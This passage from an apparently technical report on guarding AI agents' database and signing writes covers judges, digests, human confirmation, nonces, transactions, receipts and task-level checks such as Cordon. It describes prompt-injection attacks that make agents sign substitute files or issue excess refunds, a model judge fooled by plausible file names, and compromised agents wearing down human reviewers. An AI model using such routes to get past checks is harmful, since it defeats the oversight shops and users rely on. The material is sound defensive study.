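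The judge receives the user's prompt, the tool name, the key, the file name, the size, the start of the document's digest and the note about outside content. It never receives the document or anything the agent wrote in its own words. It can approve the write, block it or report that it is unsure. A block is final. Otherwise, the system asks a person to decide when the session has taken in outside content, the judge is unsure, or nobody registered a digest. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system refuses the write.

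The main test used injected instructions from AgentDojo and ran 12 scenarios four times on each of three models, for 144 trials. Attacks succeeded 18.1 percent of the time with the protective layers off, and never with all five layers on and a digest registered in advance. All 10 attempts at legitimate tasks succeeded with the layers on.

Sambrook and Sovio attribute the zero result to the fixed layers. The registered digest stopped every attempt to get a different document signed, and attempts to steal the key failed because there was no key file to read. Both results follow from the design, so more trials would hardly strengthen them. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions and left out a fourth model, against which only one of 48 attacks succeeded, so the 18.1 percent does not estimate how often such attacks succeed in practice.

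The test measured the judge alone, with the digest comparison and the human decision switched off. The user's prompt named a contract, and the attacker tried to get a different file signed.

| Name of the substitute file | Attacks that succeeded without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the contract | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Like a later version of the contract | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

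When the name was plausible, the judge approved the substitute in all 60 trials. The attack still did not always succeed, presumably because the agent did not always follow the injected instruction. The judge was also useless when the prompt named no document, since it had nothing to compare with the file name. It was testing only whether the file name looked right, and the agent chooses that name. Keeping the agent's prose out of the judge's input prevented the agent from persuading the judge, but left the judge with very little evidence of what the agent was about to sign.

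Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the guarantee depends on the digest if the operator registered one and otherwise on a person, but never on the judge. They keep the judge because it can block crude attacks without interrupting anyone, though they note that a deployment could omit it to save about a second per request. On their hardware, the judge handled fewer than one request per second, so the average wait was 23.6 seconds with 20 agents signing at once.

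The evidence for human review is weak, however. In the tests with no registered digest, an agent worked through an inbox, and the judge approved all 264 signing calls. The attack success rate still fell to zero because the system escalated those calls and no one responded before the time limit. In one of the legitimate tasks, the test program approved the escalated request automatically. The study therefore shows that the system asks a person at the right moments, but it doesn't show whether that person would answer correctly.

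Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same principle could cover a payment, with the operator committing to the amount and recipient before the agent reads an invoice. For the refund, the employee's client can register the operation, order, amount and currency before the agent opens the customer's message. The client cannot register a digest of the whole canonical form, because the gateway adds the order's version and other facts later. The gateway should therefore compare those four fields, or a separate digest of them.

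An agent that writes to storage also needs better tracking of outside content than this prototype has. The prototype's warning is lost when an agent saves text in one session and reads it back in another. The prototype avoids this problem by giving the agent no tool for writing files, but an agent whose job is to write needs one.

### Why most alarms are false

Bad writes are rare in normal operation, and this makes even an accurate judge less useful than its error rates suggest. Assume that agents request 10,000 writes, of which 10 are bad, and that the judge detects 90 percent of bad writes and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of good ones:

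```
caught        = 10 × 0.90      = 9
missed        = 10 − 9         = 1
false alarms  = 9,990 × 0.01   ≈ 100
alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%
```

About 11 out of 12 alarms are for legitimate writes. If the gateway refuses every write that triggers an alarm, roughly 100 customers have to wait for money the shop owes them. If a person reviews the alarms instead, they soon learn that nearly every flagged write should be approved.

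The table below shows that better detection does little to change this. The last row uses the 83 percent detection rate and 0.4 percent false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on two separate sets of real actions.

| Detection | False-alarm rate | Bad writes caught, of 10 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
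| 83% | 0.4% | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

The most effective way to raise the share of alarms that are correct is to send the judge fewer good writes. If the employee specified the order and the amount, a plain comparison can check the write without the judge. The judge then handles only the vaguer requests, where bad writes are probably more common.

The calculation also assumes that each bad write has an independent 90 percent chance of detection. This is reasonable for accidental errors but not for attacks. In the keystore study, the plausible file name got past the judge every time, so an attacker who finds one such weakness can keep using it. The rules then have to limit the damage, for instance by capping the total that the shop refunds in a day.

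### What people approve

If neither the rules nor the judge can settle a request, the gateway can ask a person. The data on how carefully people answer is discouraging and comes mostly from coding agents. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 gave the figure as 97 percent. Careful users could also approve most prompts, because most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests.

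The August article also describes a more direct test of attention, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

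Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. The experiment supports this for routine coding prompts, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. An employee who is responsible for the shop's refunds might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

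Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the check. In the same data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically allow some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. If a shop asks for confirmation of every refund, its employees will probably look for similar shortcuts.

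### Bybit: a genuine signature on a hidden transaction

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action if the screen describes it incorrectly. The FBI (2025) reported that North Korea stole about 1.5 billion dollars in digital currency from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from at least three people, and all of them signed.

The signers reviewed and signed transactions on a web page from the company Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) summarises an interim report by Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and altered a script in Safe's cloud storage, which the signers' browsers then loaded. The script behaved normally for almost everybody else, and the attackers restored clean copies two minutes after the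 theft. Sygnia found no sign that the attackers had broken into Bybit's own systems.

The page showed the signers a routine transfer between two of Bybit's wallets, while the script sent a different transaction to their signing devices. That transaction replaced the code that controlled the wallet, which then let the attackers empty it. The signatures were genuine and matched the bytes the devices had received.

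Accounts differ on how far the signers were to blame. An expert quoted in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, says they approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware devices. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, agree that a careful review could have prevented the theft. But they add that the data was not human-readable, and that Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of a similar form the month before. It seems unreasonable to rely on people to decode machine data during routine approvals.

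Requiring three signatures did not help either, because all the signers relied on the same web page. A shop that requires both an employee and a manager to approve a large refund has the same weakness if they both look at the same dashboard.

Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that display what they are about to sign, a wallet that supports only the few operations Bybit needed, and a separate service that checks transactions against a policy. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains a standard for readable transaction descriptions that wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched in May 2026. Anyone can contribute a description, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet decides whose reviews to trust. Readable descriptions make the display useful to ordinary people, but a wrong description that passes review would mislead everyone who relies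 on it.

### Binding a confirmation to the write

A person's confirmation should cover the same digest as the gateway's signed approval. If the employee merely clicks "yes" in a chat, nothing ties the answer to a particular order or amount, and the agent could change either one afterwards. The gateway can proceed as follows:

1. It puts the request in canonical form, runs the rules and carries out a trial run.
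2. It sends the canonical request and the result of the trial to the employee's device.
3. The device computes the digest from the request it received and displays the fields of that same request.
4. If the employee agrees, the device signs the digest with a nonce and an expiry, under a purpose label used only for human confirmations.
5. The gateway verifies that signature, runs the rules again and issues the signed approval for the same digest.

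The rules run twice because the employee may take an hour to answer, and the customer may have received another refund in the meantime. The time limit on the signed approval should start only in the fifth step. Otherwise the builder would have to allow an hour for a write that takes less than a second.

The screen should show the effect of the write, not the agent's account of it. For the refund, that might be the following:

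| Shown to the employee | Source |
|---|---|
| "Refund order 7319, 42.00 euros" | The employee's original instruction |
| Refund 42.00 EUR on order 7319 | The canonical request |
| Customer's balance rises by 42.00 EUR | The trial run |
| Refunds today would be 72.00 of 100.00 EUR | The gateway's policy check |

A swapped digit is much easier to see when the instruction is next to the request. If the agent explains the refund, the screen should label the explanation as the agent's and keep it apart from the rest. Anthropic removes such explanations from its classifier's input because they can be persuasive, and they may persuade people too.

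The confirmation screen must not depend on anything the agent can change. If the agent is allowed to edit customer names, it could give one customer another's name, and the screen would show the wrong name. Order numbers and account identifiers that the agent cannot edit are more reliable. The code that draws the screen belongs to the trusted part of the system and should come from a different source than the web pages the agent helps maintain.

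### Limiting how often people are asked

Repeated requests wear down even a careful reviewer. Suppose a reviewer refuses 90 percent of bad requests, and an agent under an attacker's control can keep asking. The chance that at least one bad request gets through after `n` attempts is:

```
1 − 0.9^n

n = 1    10%
n = 3    27%
n = 25   93%
```

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a system that relied on human review alone, with no fixed rules. A compromised model obtained a severe action in 92.6 percent of episodes when the simulated reviewer never tired, and in every episode when the reviewer could tire. The reviewer was a formula with assumed error rates. Those rates were generous, since the reviewer initially caught about 90 percent of bad requests, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent.

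They propose an approval budget: after a fixed number of confirmation requests in one session, the gateway refuses any more without asking the reviewer. With a budget of three, the reviewer in the calculation above lets a bad request through in 27 percent of attacked sessions instead of nearly all. The agent must not be able to reset the count by opening a new session. Auto mode similarly stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total.

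The builder also has to choose which requests a person must confirm. In the simulation, asking about less dangerous writes when the agent had read untrusted content earlier in the session reduced the average harm score from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of 10. This required about one confirmation for every two ordinary tasks. Asking about the most dangerous operations added nothing to the task-specific check, which had already blocked every unauthorised request of that kind.

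For the shop, this suggests that the gateway needn't ask anyone when the employee specified the order and the amount and the request matches both. It would ask when the agent chose either value itself, especially after reading a customer's message. An attacker could still use up the budget with pointless requests and block a legitimate refund. The employee can then enter that refund by hand, and the exhausted budget is a warning that somebody should look at the session.

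## Committing exactly what was approved

A signed approval describes a write and the data around it at the moment the gateway checked them. The executor acts later, perhaps after a few milliseconds, or several minutes if the approval waited in a queue. Security engineers call a failure in this gap a time-of-check to time-of-use error. For the refund of 42.00 euros on order 7319, a compromised agent might change the amount to 420.00 euros or submit the same approval twice. A colleague might also refund the order before the agent's request arrives.

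The executor can detect the changed amount from the digest and the second use from the nonce. Neither reveals the colleague's refund, because the approval is still genuine and unused, so the executor must also check the current data before it writes.

### The executor's procedure

1. Recompute the digest from the request it is about to carry out, and compare it with the digest in the approval.
2. Verify the gateway's signature.
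3. Check that the approval has not expired.
4. Begin a database transaction and consume the nonce, by inserting it into a table that accepts each value only once.
5. Recheck the conditions for the write on current data.
6. Perform the write.
7. Record the decision and commit.

The last four steps share one transaction, so they all take effect or none does. In PostgreSQL they might look like this, where `refundable` is the amount that the shop can still refund on an order:

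```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO used_nonces (nonce) VALUES (:nonce);  -- fails on a repeat

UPDATE orders
SET refundable = refundable - 42.00, version = version + 1
WHERE order_number = '7319'
  AND status = 'paid'
  AND refundable >= 42.00;                        -- must change one row

INSERT INTO refunds (order_number, amount, currency)
VALUES ('7319', 42.00, 'EUR');
INSERT INTO decisions (nonce, digest, result)
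VALUES (:nonce, :digest, 'committed');
COMMIT;
```

The `UPDATE` is a conditional write, meaning the database tests the conditions and makes the change in one statement. If the conditions fail, PostgreSQL changes no row and raises no error, so the executor has to count the changed rows. If the count is zero, the executor skips the refund and commits a record of the refusal instead. The example leaves out the daily limit, which involves other rows.

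The executor should check the approval's expiry again inside the transaction. *ZeroGate* reports a defect in an early version of its own gate, which read the clock before waiting for a database lock. An approval could expire during the wait and still pass. The corrected gate reads the clock after it acquires the lock. In PostgreSQL this requires `clock_timestamp()`, because `now()` returns the transaction's start time.

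### When the nonce is in another store

Some builders will want to keep used nonces in a fast cache outside the database. The nonce and the refund then can't be written in a single transaction, so a crash between the two writes leaves one recorded without the other.

| Order of steps | State after the crash | If someone resubmits the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce, then refund | Spent approval, no refund | The executor refuses, and the customer waits for a new approval |
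| Refund, then nonce | Refund recorded, approval apparently unused | The customer may get another 42.00 euros |

When the nonce and the refund are written in one transaction, a crash before the commit saves neither, and a crash afterwards leaves both in place. If the connection drops during the commit and the executor cannot tell whether the commit succeeded, it can reconnect and look up the nonce, which is present only if the refund is too.

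If two executors look up a nonce before either has inserted it, both will find it unused, so the database also needs a uniqueness constraint to make one insertion fail. When *ZeroGate* gave the same approval to eight processes sharing a database, only one succeeded. But two regions with separate nonce databases could each accept the same approval, so all executors for a store need to share one nonce table.

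A restore can still erase recent nonces. Keeping a second copy elsewhere helps, though a crash can leave it slightly out of date. A simpler fix is to keep the executor stopped after a restore until every earlier approval has expired. If approvals last five minutes, the executor stays stopped for five minutes.

### From version 17 to version 18

Suppose order 7319 is at version 17 when the gateway approves the refund and at version 18 when the executor is about to write. A colleague may have added a note or already refunded the order in full.

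| What the colleague did | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| Added a note | Refuses | Allows |
| Refunded the order | Refuses | Refuses |

A version check adds `AND version = 17` to the conditional write, so nobody has to work out which facts matter. A condition check tests only the listed facts, here the order's status and the amount left to refund, so the note doesn't affect it.

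Ignoring the note could be a mistake, because it might record that the missing parcel has turned up, and no condition in the `UPDATE` would detect that. If a person or a model judge read the order's notes before approving the refund, a version check is safer because it sends the changed order back to them.

### Measuring the trade-off

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) compares these checks on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role. It pairs harmful and harmless changes that arrive after the agent has read the data. In one pair, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation at version 17. Then either the validation result changes to "failed" or somebody updates an audit field. Either change moves the snapshot to version 18.

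The main test ran on PostgreSQL with scripted requests, each correct for the data the agent had read. Another program made a change at the worst possible moment, either just before the write or between a check and the write. Each method was tested on 3,520 cases, and the change was harmless in 1,600 of them.

| Method | Unsafe writes, of all cases | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | Median time |
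|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Refuse after any change in the system | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition check in the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock before the check | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Ask another service for permission, then write | 9.1% | 0% | 0.32 ms |

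A separate check was no better than none when the change arrived between the check and the write. Asking another service failed in the same way if somebody revoked the permission just after the service answered. Serializable transactions took longer because the database detects conflicting changes and makes the program try again. The version check allowed the remaining 20 percent of harmless changes because they affected only monitoring data and did not change the record's version.

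The 45.5 percent figure reflects deliberately bad timing. In a second test, up to 16 writers made changes at random moments, and writes checked in a separate step were unsafe in at most 0.2 percent of attempts. Unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0 percent of attempts in one busy configuration. Accidental collisions in so short a gap are therefore rare, but an attacker who can influence the timing may be able to cause them.

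A version check causes more needless refusals when people make harmless edits more often. In the same test, these refusals rose from 4.8 to 45.5 percent of attempts as the configured share of harmless changes rose from 10 to 70 percent. A version check would probably cause little trouble for a refund that commits within a second of its approval, but more if the executor required a version that a person had reviewed an hour earlier.

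### What the conditions leave out

A condition check doesn't stop dangers that its list of conditions leaves out. Zheng and colleagues added five such dangers, including an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and the condition check let all five through every time. The version check stopped the three that changed the same record. It did not stop an exhausted quota or a new reference to a file due for deletion, because those changes were in other tables.

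The shop's daily limit has the same problem, since another refund for the customer changes neither order 7319 nor its version. The researchers tested a repair on the file deletion. They first extended the conditional write with a search for references. The search found references that were already committed, but in all 100 trials it missed one that another program was still committing when the deletion began.

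The repair that worked made both programs lock the file's row first. Once the deletion program had the lock, it searched for references in a new statement. There were no unsafe deletions in 100 trials, and the median time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The shop likewise needs to lock the customer's row first and then add up the day's refunds in a separate statement, because at PostgreSQL's default isolation level each statement reads the data as it stood when that statement began.

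Conditions with suitable locks seem better for frequent, well-understood writes such as refunds. Rare and dangerous writes, such as changing a customer's payout account, can also have a version check, since an occasional needless refusal does little harm there.

### Who supplies the version number

The gateway should record the order's version number when it reads the order, and never take that number from the agent. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 3,456 requests that three small open models had written in advance. They found that 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write when the check used the version number in the model's request, and none did when it used the number recorded by the software.

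The failures came mostly from Phi-4-mini, which gave a different version number from the one it had seen in 43.7 percent of its requests. In the refund example, the agent might see version 17 but put 18 in its request. If a colleague then refunds the order, moving it to version 18, the check passes and the customer gets a second refund.

The wording of a refusal also affects whether models retry. In another test, the models received a refusal after a harmful change, when no retry was safe. They retried 48.2 percent of the time when the refusal contained only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, but 1.6 percent of the time when it contained the failed condition and the current value. The executor should therefore return "order 7319 has nothing left to refund" rather than "version conflict". The check must still block any retry that follows.

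The same researchers developed the conditions and the scoring program and set the mix of harmful and harmless changes. The condition check's result of zero therefore shows that it enforced the listed conditions, but not whether a builder would think of the right ones.

### Retrying after a timeout

If the executor commits the refund but a network fault drops its reply, the agent's request times out. The agent cannot tell whether the write succeeded and requests the refund again. The gateway issues a new approval with a new nonce, so a check against the nonce table does not detect the duplicate.

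The employee's client prevents a retry from issuing a second refund by sending the same request identifier, called an idempotency key, with every attempt. The executor stores the key and the result in the same transaction as the refund, with a uniqueness constraint on the key. When the key arrives again, the executor returns the stored result and writes nothing. The agent should not create the key, because it might choose a new one for the retry.

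The gateway has to look up the key before it applies the policy. If the customer had already received 30.00 euros that day, the first attempt would have brought the total to 72.00. If the gateway treated a retry as a new request, it would calculate a total of 114.00 and refuse the retry. The agent might then tell the employee that the refund had failed, although the first attempt had gone through.

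If a request reuses a key with a different order, amount or currency, the executor should refuse it. The executor should compare only those fields, because the whole digest also covers the order's version, which the first refund changed.

Keys also need to last longer than nonces. The executor can delete a nonce soon after its approval expires, allowing for clock differences, but an employee may retry a refund the next morning. *ZeroGate* cites the payment company Stripe as a service that documents how it compares repeated requests and how long it keeps keys.

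### Effects that leave the database

The shop's database records a refund, but a payment provider sends the money, and the provider's database cannot take part in the shop's transaction. If the executor calls the provider before committing and the commit fails, the money may be sent without the shop having any record of it. If the executor commits first and crashes before calling the provider, the shop has recorded a refund that has not been sent.

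An outbox is a table of messages waiting to be sent. The executor inserts the message "pay 42.00 euros for this refund" in the same transaction that records the refund. A separate worker reads the table, calls the provider and marks the message as sent. The message therefore exists only if the refund is recorded, and it survives a crash.

The worker may still crash after the provider has paid but before marking the message, and it will then send the message again. The provider must recognise the repeated request, usually from an idempotency key in the call. If the provider does not support such keys, the worker should look up the payment before trying again and leave doubtful cases to a person.

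Anyone who can insert a row into the outbox can trigger a payment, so the outbox needs the same write restrictions as the refunds table. The worker holds the provider's credentials and belongs to the trusted part of the system.

### ZeroGate: permission to write and proof of the write

*ZeroGate* controls writes to a cloud storage service, which cannot be part of a local transaction. Each signed pass authorizes one exact upload. Just before the upload, trusted client software rebuilds the request from the bytes it is about to send. The gate checks this request against the pass, marks the nonce as used and stores a receipt, all in one local database transaction.

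The paper calls the result an admission, which is permission to release one request. Because an admission is not evidence that the upload took place, the system checks by reading the stored file back and comparing it with the approved content. An operator's screen should show "approved", "sent, result unknown" and "confirmed" as separate states.

In one test, the researchers killed the process after admission but before the upload. The receipt existed and the nonce had been used, but the upload service had no record of a file. The gate refused to admit the pass again, so the test program completed the upload from a saved copy of the original request. It had to do so within the pass's five-minute lifetime, because the upload service also checks expiry. *ZeroGate* has no worker that performs this recovery automatically.

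In another test, the client discarded the reply to a successful upload and retried it. The retry returned the same stored file, because the service creates a file only if none exists and checks the content of any existing file. A payment or an email would need different protection.

In the main experiment, all 4,800 uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud succeeded, and separately downloaded copies matched the approved content. For half the uploads, a pass was requested when a worker picked them up, and for the other half, it had been obtained in advance. "Final step" in the table is the time from that pickup until the gate allowed the upload. For 95 percent of uploads, this time was no longer than the figure given.

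| Simultaneous workers | Final step, pass on request | Final step, pass in advance | Average total time, pass on request | Average total time, pass in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Preparing a pass shortened the final step but lengthened the whole process, because each upload waited until the whole batch had passes. This can suit work that has to wait anyway, such as refunds that the shop pays every evening. The wait also gives the data more time to change, which makes the final recheck more important.

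The gate compares the pass with its stored copy of the policy version, so if both are out of date, they still match. The upload service also accepts a receipt from the caller without confirming that the gate issued it, so anyone with the service's credential could forge one. An executor that verifies the gateway's signature on an approval prevents this forgery. The measurements come from one deployment run by the paper's author, and each fault scenario ran only once.

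### Receipts and hash-chained logs

If a customer disputes a refund next month, the shop will need the record from the executor's last step. By then, anyone who controls the database could have edited that record. A signed receipt helps because nobody can alter it undetected without the signing key, but someone who controls the database can still delete it.

A hash chain, like the one in aiAuthZ's log, makes deletions visible as well. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes this formula for records of agent actions:

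```
chain_hash(n) = SHA-256( content_hash(n) + chain_hash(n−1)
                         + timestamp(n) + agent identifier )
```

Changing or removing record 40 breaks the link to record 41. But whoever holds both the log and the signing key can rebuild the chain from record 40 onwards, and deleting the newest records breaks no link. Emirdag therefore gives the chain to an independent custodian, who checks each new record against the previous one before accepting it. A small shop could get part of this benefit by sending the latest hash to its accountant every evening.

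Each record in the chain has to wait for the one before it, so if the executor extended the chain inside the refund transaction, refunds would have to queue behind one another. The executor can instead save an ordinary record in the transaction and let another program add it to the chain shortly afterwards.

Receipts and logs prevent nothing by themselves. An executor that never checked an approval could still produce a valid chain of signed records describing bad refunds. Emirdag states that the evidence does not show that an action was correct or legal. A log limits damage only if somebody reads it and acts, for instance by revoking a key.

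*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt for the access decision itself. The receipt names the tool, the result (such as "allow" or "deny"), the signer and the time, and can include a hash of the policy and a link to the previous receipt. An executor must not accept an "allow" receipt as a signed approval, because the required fields include no digest of the arguments, no expiry and no nonce. A receipt for one refund could therefore pass for permission to make another.

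*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) distinguishes whether an action was permitted from what the agent did, much as *ZeroGate* separates an admission from evidence of an upload.

### Status of the IETF documents

The formats by Farley, Emirdag and Mih are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. None of the three is a standard. A draft is valid for at most six months and, according to the notice it carries, should be cited only as work in progress.

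| Document | Latest known version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Farley | 03, 29 August 2026 | Informational, independent submission, expires 2 March 2027 |
| Emirdag | 00, 13 April 2026 | Informational, individual draft, stated expiry 15 October 2026 |
| Mih | 02, 6 July 2026 | Individual draft |

Emirdag and Mih build on SCITT, a general architecture for publishing signed statements in a log that outsiders can check. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines SCITT. That document went through the IETF's own process with the intended status of Proposed Standard and became RFC 9943 in June 2026, but the drafts that use it do not share its status.

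Farley's format is still changing. Version 03 allows two layouts whose signatures cover different bytes, so a verifier must identify the layout before checking a receipt. A builder who adopts the format now should store the draft's version number with every receipt.

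## Judging the writes of a whole task together

Suppose an employee asks the agent to settle a customer's complaints, and the agent requests a refund of 42.00 euros on each of three orders. If the gateway compares each refund separately with a limit of 100 euros, all three pass, but together they total 126.00 euros, which is over the customer's daily limit.

*Cordon* explains this kind of failure in general terms. Every check bases its decision on part of what has happened. If that part is the same in a permitted history and a forbidden one, the check has to give both the same answer:

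```
π(H) = π(H′)  ⇒  the same decision for H and H′
```

In the example, `H` is a day on which this refund is the customer's first, `H′` is a day on which it is the third, and `π` keeps only the current request. The request is identical on both days, so examining it more carefully would not help. The gateway needs more of the history, and the rule determines which part.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the gateway has to keep |
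|---|---|---|
| Limit on a total | At most 100 euros per customer per day | A running count for each customer |
| Limit on a flow of information | One customer's bank details must not reach another customer | A record of what the agent derived each write from |

### Limits on totals

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, call the failure with the three refunds a cumulative sum violation.

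The count has to cover the same unit as the policy's limit. The shop's limit applies to each customer, so a separate count for each order or session would miss a customer who exceeds the limit across several of them.

If the gateway adds up only committed refunds, it can sign all three approvals before the executor commits any. The executor recalculates the total at each commit and refuses the third refund, so the limit holds. But by then the customer has received 84.00 euros, and the agent may already have promised 126.00. To refuse the group in advance, the gateway must also include approved refunds not yet committed in its total, and subtract any whose approval expires unused.

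A total can also grow after the check. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a manager must review any account with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000, but no step repeats the check, and the system issues a quote automatically. The remedy is to repeat the check just before issuing the quote, as the executor does before it commits a refund.

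That recheck should start from the original records. In another of their examples, a manager must review any insurance application with three or more irregularities. The system finds four, but later steps explain one away, merge another with an earlier claim and classify a third as minor. Each step stays within its authority, but the final count is one, so no manager reviews the application.

When several agents share a limit, each needs its own part of it. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, subtracts whatever an agent passes to another from the first agent's budget, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by passing on a negative amount. The next version fixed this.

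### Flows of information

Suppose the agent reads a customer's bank details while investigating a refund, writes a summary of the case, and later uses the summary in a message to somebody else. Each step is permitted. A filter that searches the message for account numbers will miss the leak if the summary spells out the number in words.

The gateway therefore needs a record of where the message's contents came from. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), several recent systems judge the safety of a tool call by the origin and use of its values as well as their content. The same record helps against prompt injection, because a rule can forbid taking a payout account from a customer's email.

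Software can track exactly how an ordinary program copies and combines values, but a language model's output doesn't show which parts of the input influenced it. A cautious system can assume that everything the agent has read influenced everything it writes afterwards, but it will soon block legitimate work.

Finer tracking misses some flows and reports others that aren't real. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs such flows from records of an agent's run. On 400 test scenarios that its developers wrote, NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of the flows, and 92.1 percent of those it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system called FIDES. NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help an investigator but cannot stop a write.

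### Cordon: one commit for the whole task

*Cordon* delays the lasting effects of a task until it can check them together, and calls the result a semantic transaction. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarises them, saves a note and prepares a message for the on-call team.

1. **Start the transaction.** *Cordon* intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and assigns it to the current task. Later calls in the task stay in the same transaction, including retries.
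2. **Make local changes in shadow state.** The note goes into a separate view of the files. The agent can read it there, but nobody outside the task can.
3. **Hold outward effects.** The message waits in an outbox with its recipient, its contents and the authority for sending it.
4. **Record derivations.** *Cordon* builds a graph linking each result to whatever the agent made from it. Here, the graph links the logs to the summary and the summary to the message.
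5. **Validate.** *Cordon* checks the graph, the local changes and the waiting effects against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the policy. The path from the API key to the message breaks a rule unless the recipients may receive the key.
6. **Commit or roll back.** If the task passes, *Cordon* moves the local changes into the real files and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the effects.

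The condition for committing a transaction `T` is:

```
commit(T)  ⇒  valid(T, C)  and  staged(E)  and  recoverable(W, D)
```

`C` combines the intent, authority and policy at the time of the decision. `E` is the set of outward effects, all of which must still be pending. `W` and `D` are the local writes and deletions, which *Cordon* must still be able to undo.

Before it commits, *Cordon* saves a list of the changes it is about to make. If it crashes during the commit, it compares this list with the files and either finishes the commit or rolls it back. If it crashes while a command is running, a person has to review the task, because *Cordon* cannot determine how far the command got.

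The prototype's shadow state covers files, so the shop would need an equivalent for database rows. One option is a table of proposed refunds that the payment worker never reads. Once the agent has finished, the gateway could sign one approval for the group, using the same length-prefixed fields as for a single request:

```
group digest = SHA-256( field("write-group/1") + field(digest 1)
                        + field(digest 2) + field(digest 3) )
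```

The executor would then record either all three refunds in one database transaction or none of them. In the example, the gateway rejects the group because the total is 126.00 euros, and the employee can choose which refunds to make that day.

### Results for Cordon

*Cordon* tests its system on 45 risky workflows, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The workflows combine five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once, with nine kinds of existing defence, such as sandboxes and output filters. Each defence runs as an adapter, a simplified version built for the test.

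| System | Stopped before commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| *Cordon* | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a routine helper command also changed a sensitive configuration file. The change was not visible in the request, but it appeared in shadow state, where *Cordon* blocked it. In another workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

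The comparison favours *Cordon*. *Cordon* uses workflows whose danger lies in the combination of steps, which is what its system checks, and it builds its own adapters for the competing approaches. Each workflow also tests a single kind of defence, whereas a company would normally use several together. The score of 14 out of 45 is therefore weak evidence of how well a real product, or a combination of products, would do.

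*Cordon* did not reduce performance on harmless tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent completed 87.5 percent of tasks without *Cordon* and 90.0 percent with it, a difference the researchers attribute to normal variation. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it completed 100 percent both with and without *Cordon*, which suggests that those tasks were easy.

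The average workflow took 25.55 seconds without *Cordon*. With it, the average was 31.35 seconds when every request for approval was granted and 23.64 seconds when risky requests were rejected. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, *Cordon* was about a quarter faster than the unprotected agent.

The researchers attribute the saving to *Cordon* ending dangerous runs early. That cannot be the only reason, because the agent used the fewest tokens when every request was approved. The timings also cover only risky workflows. *Cordon*'s own processing took 22 to 23 percent of the running time, so an organization whose tasks are mostly harmless would probably be slowed down.

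In 15 trials with files, *Cordon* rolled back a failed step in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue every time. Restoring the files with Git, a version control system, left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never continue. When Git's cleanup command was added, the agent could continue in 12 of 15 trials, and changed file permissions caused the three failures. None of these protections cover tools whose effects *Cordon* cannot observe.

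### When one check changes what another approved

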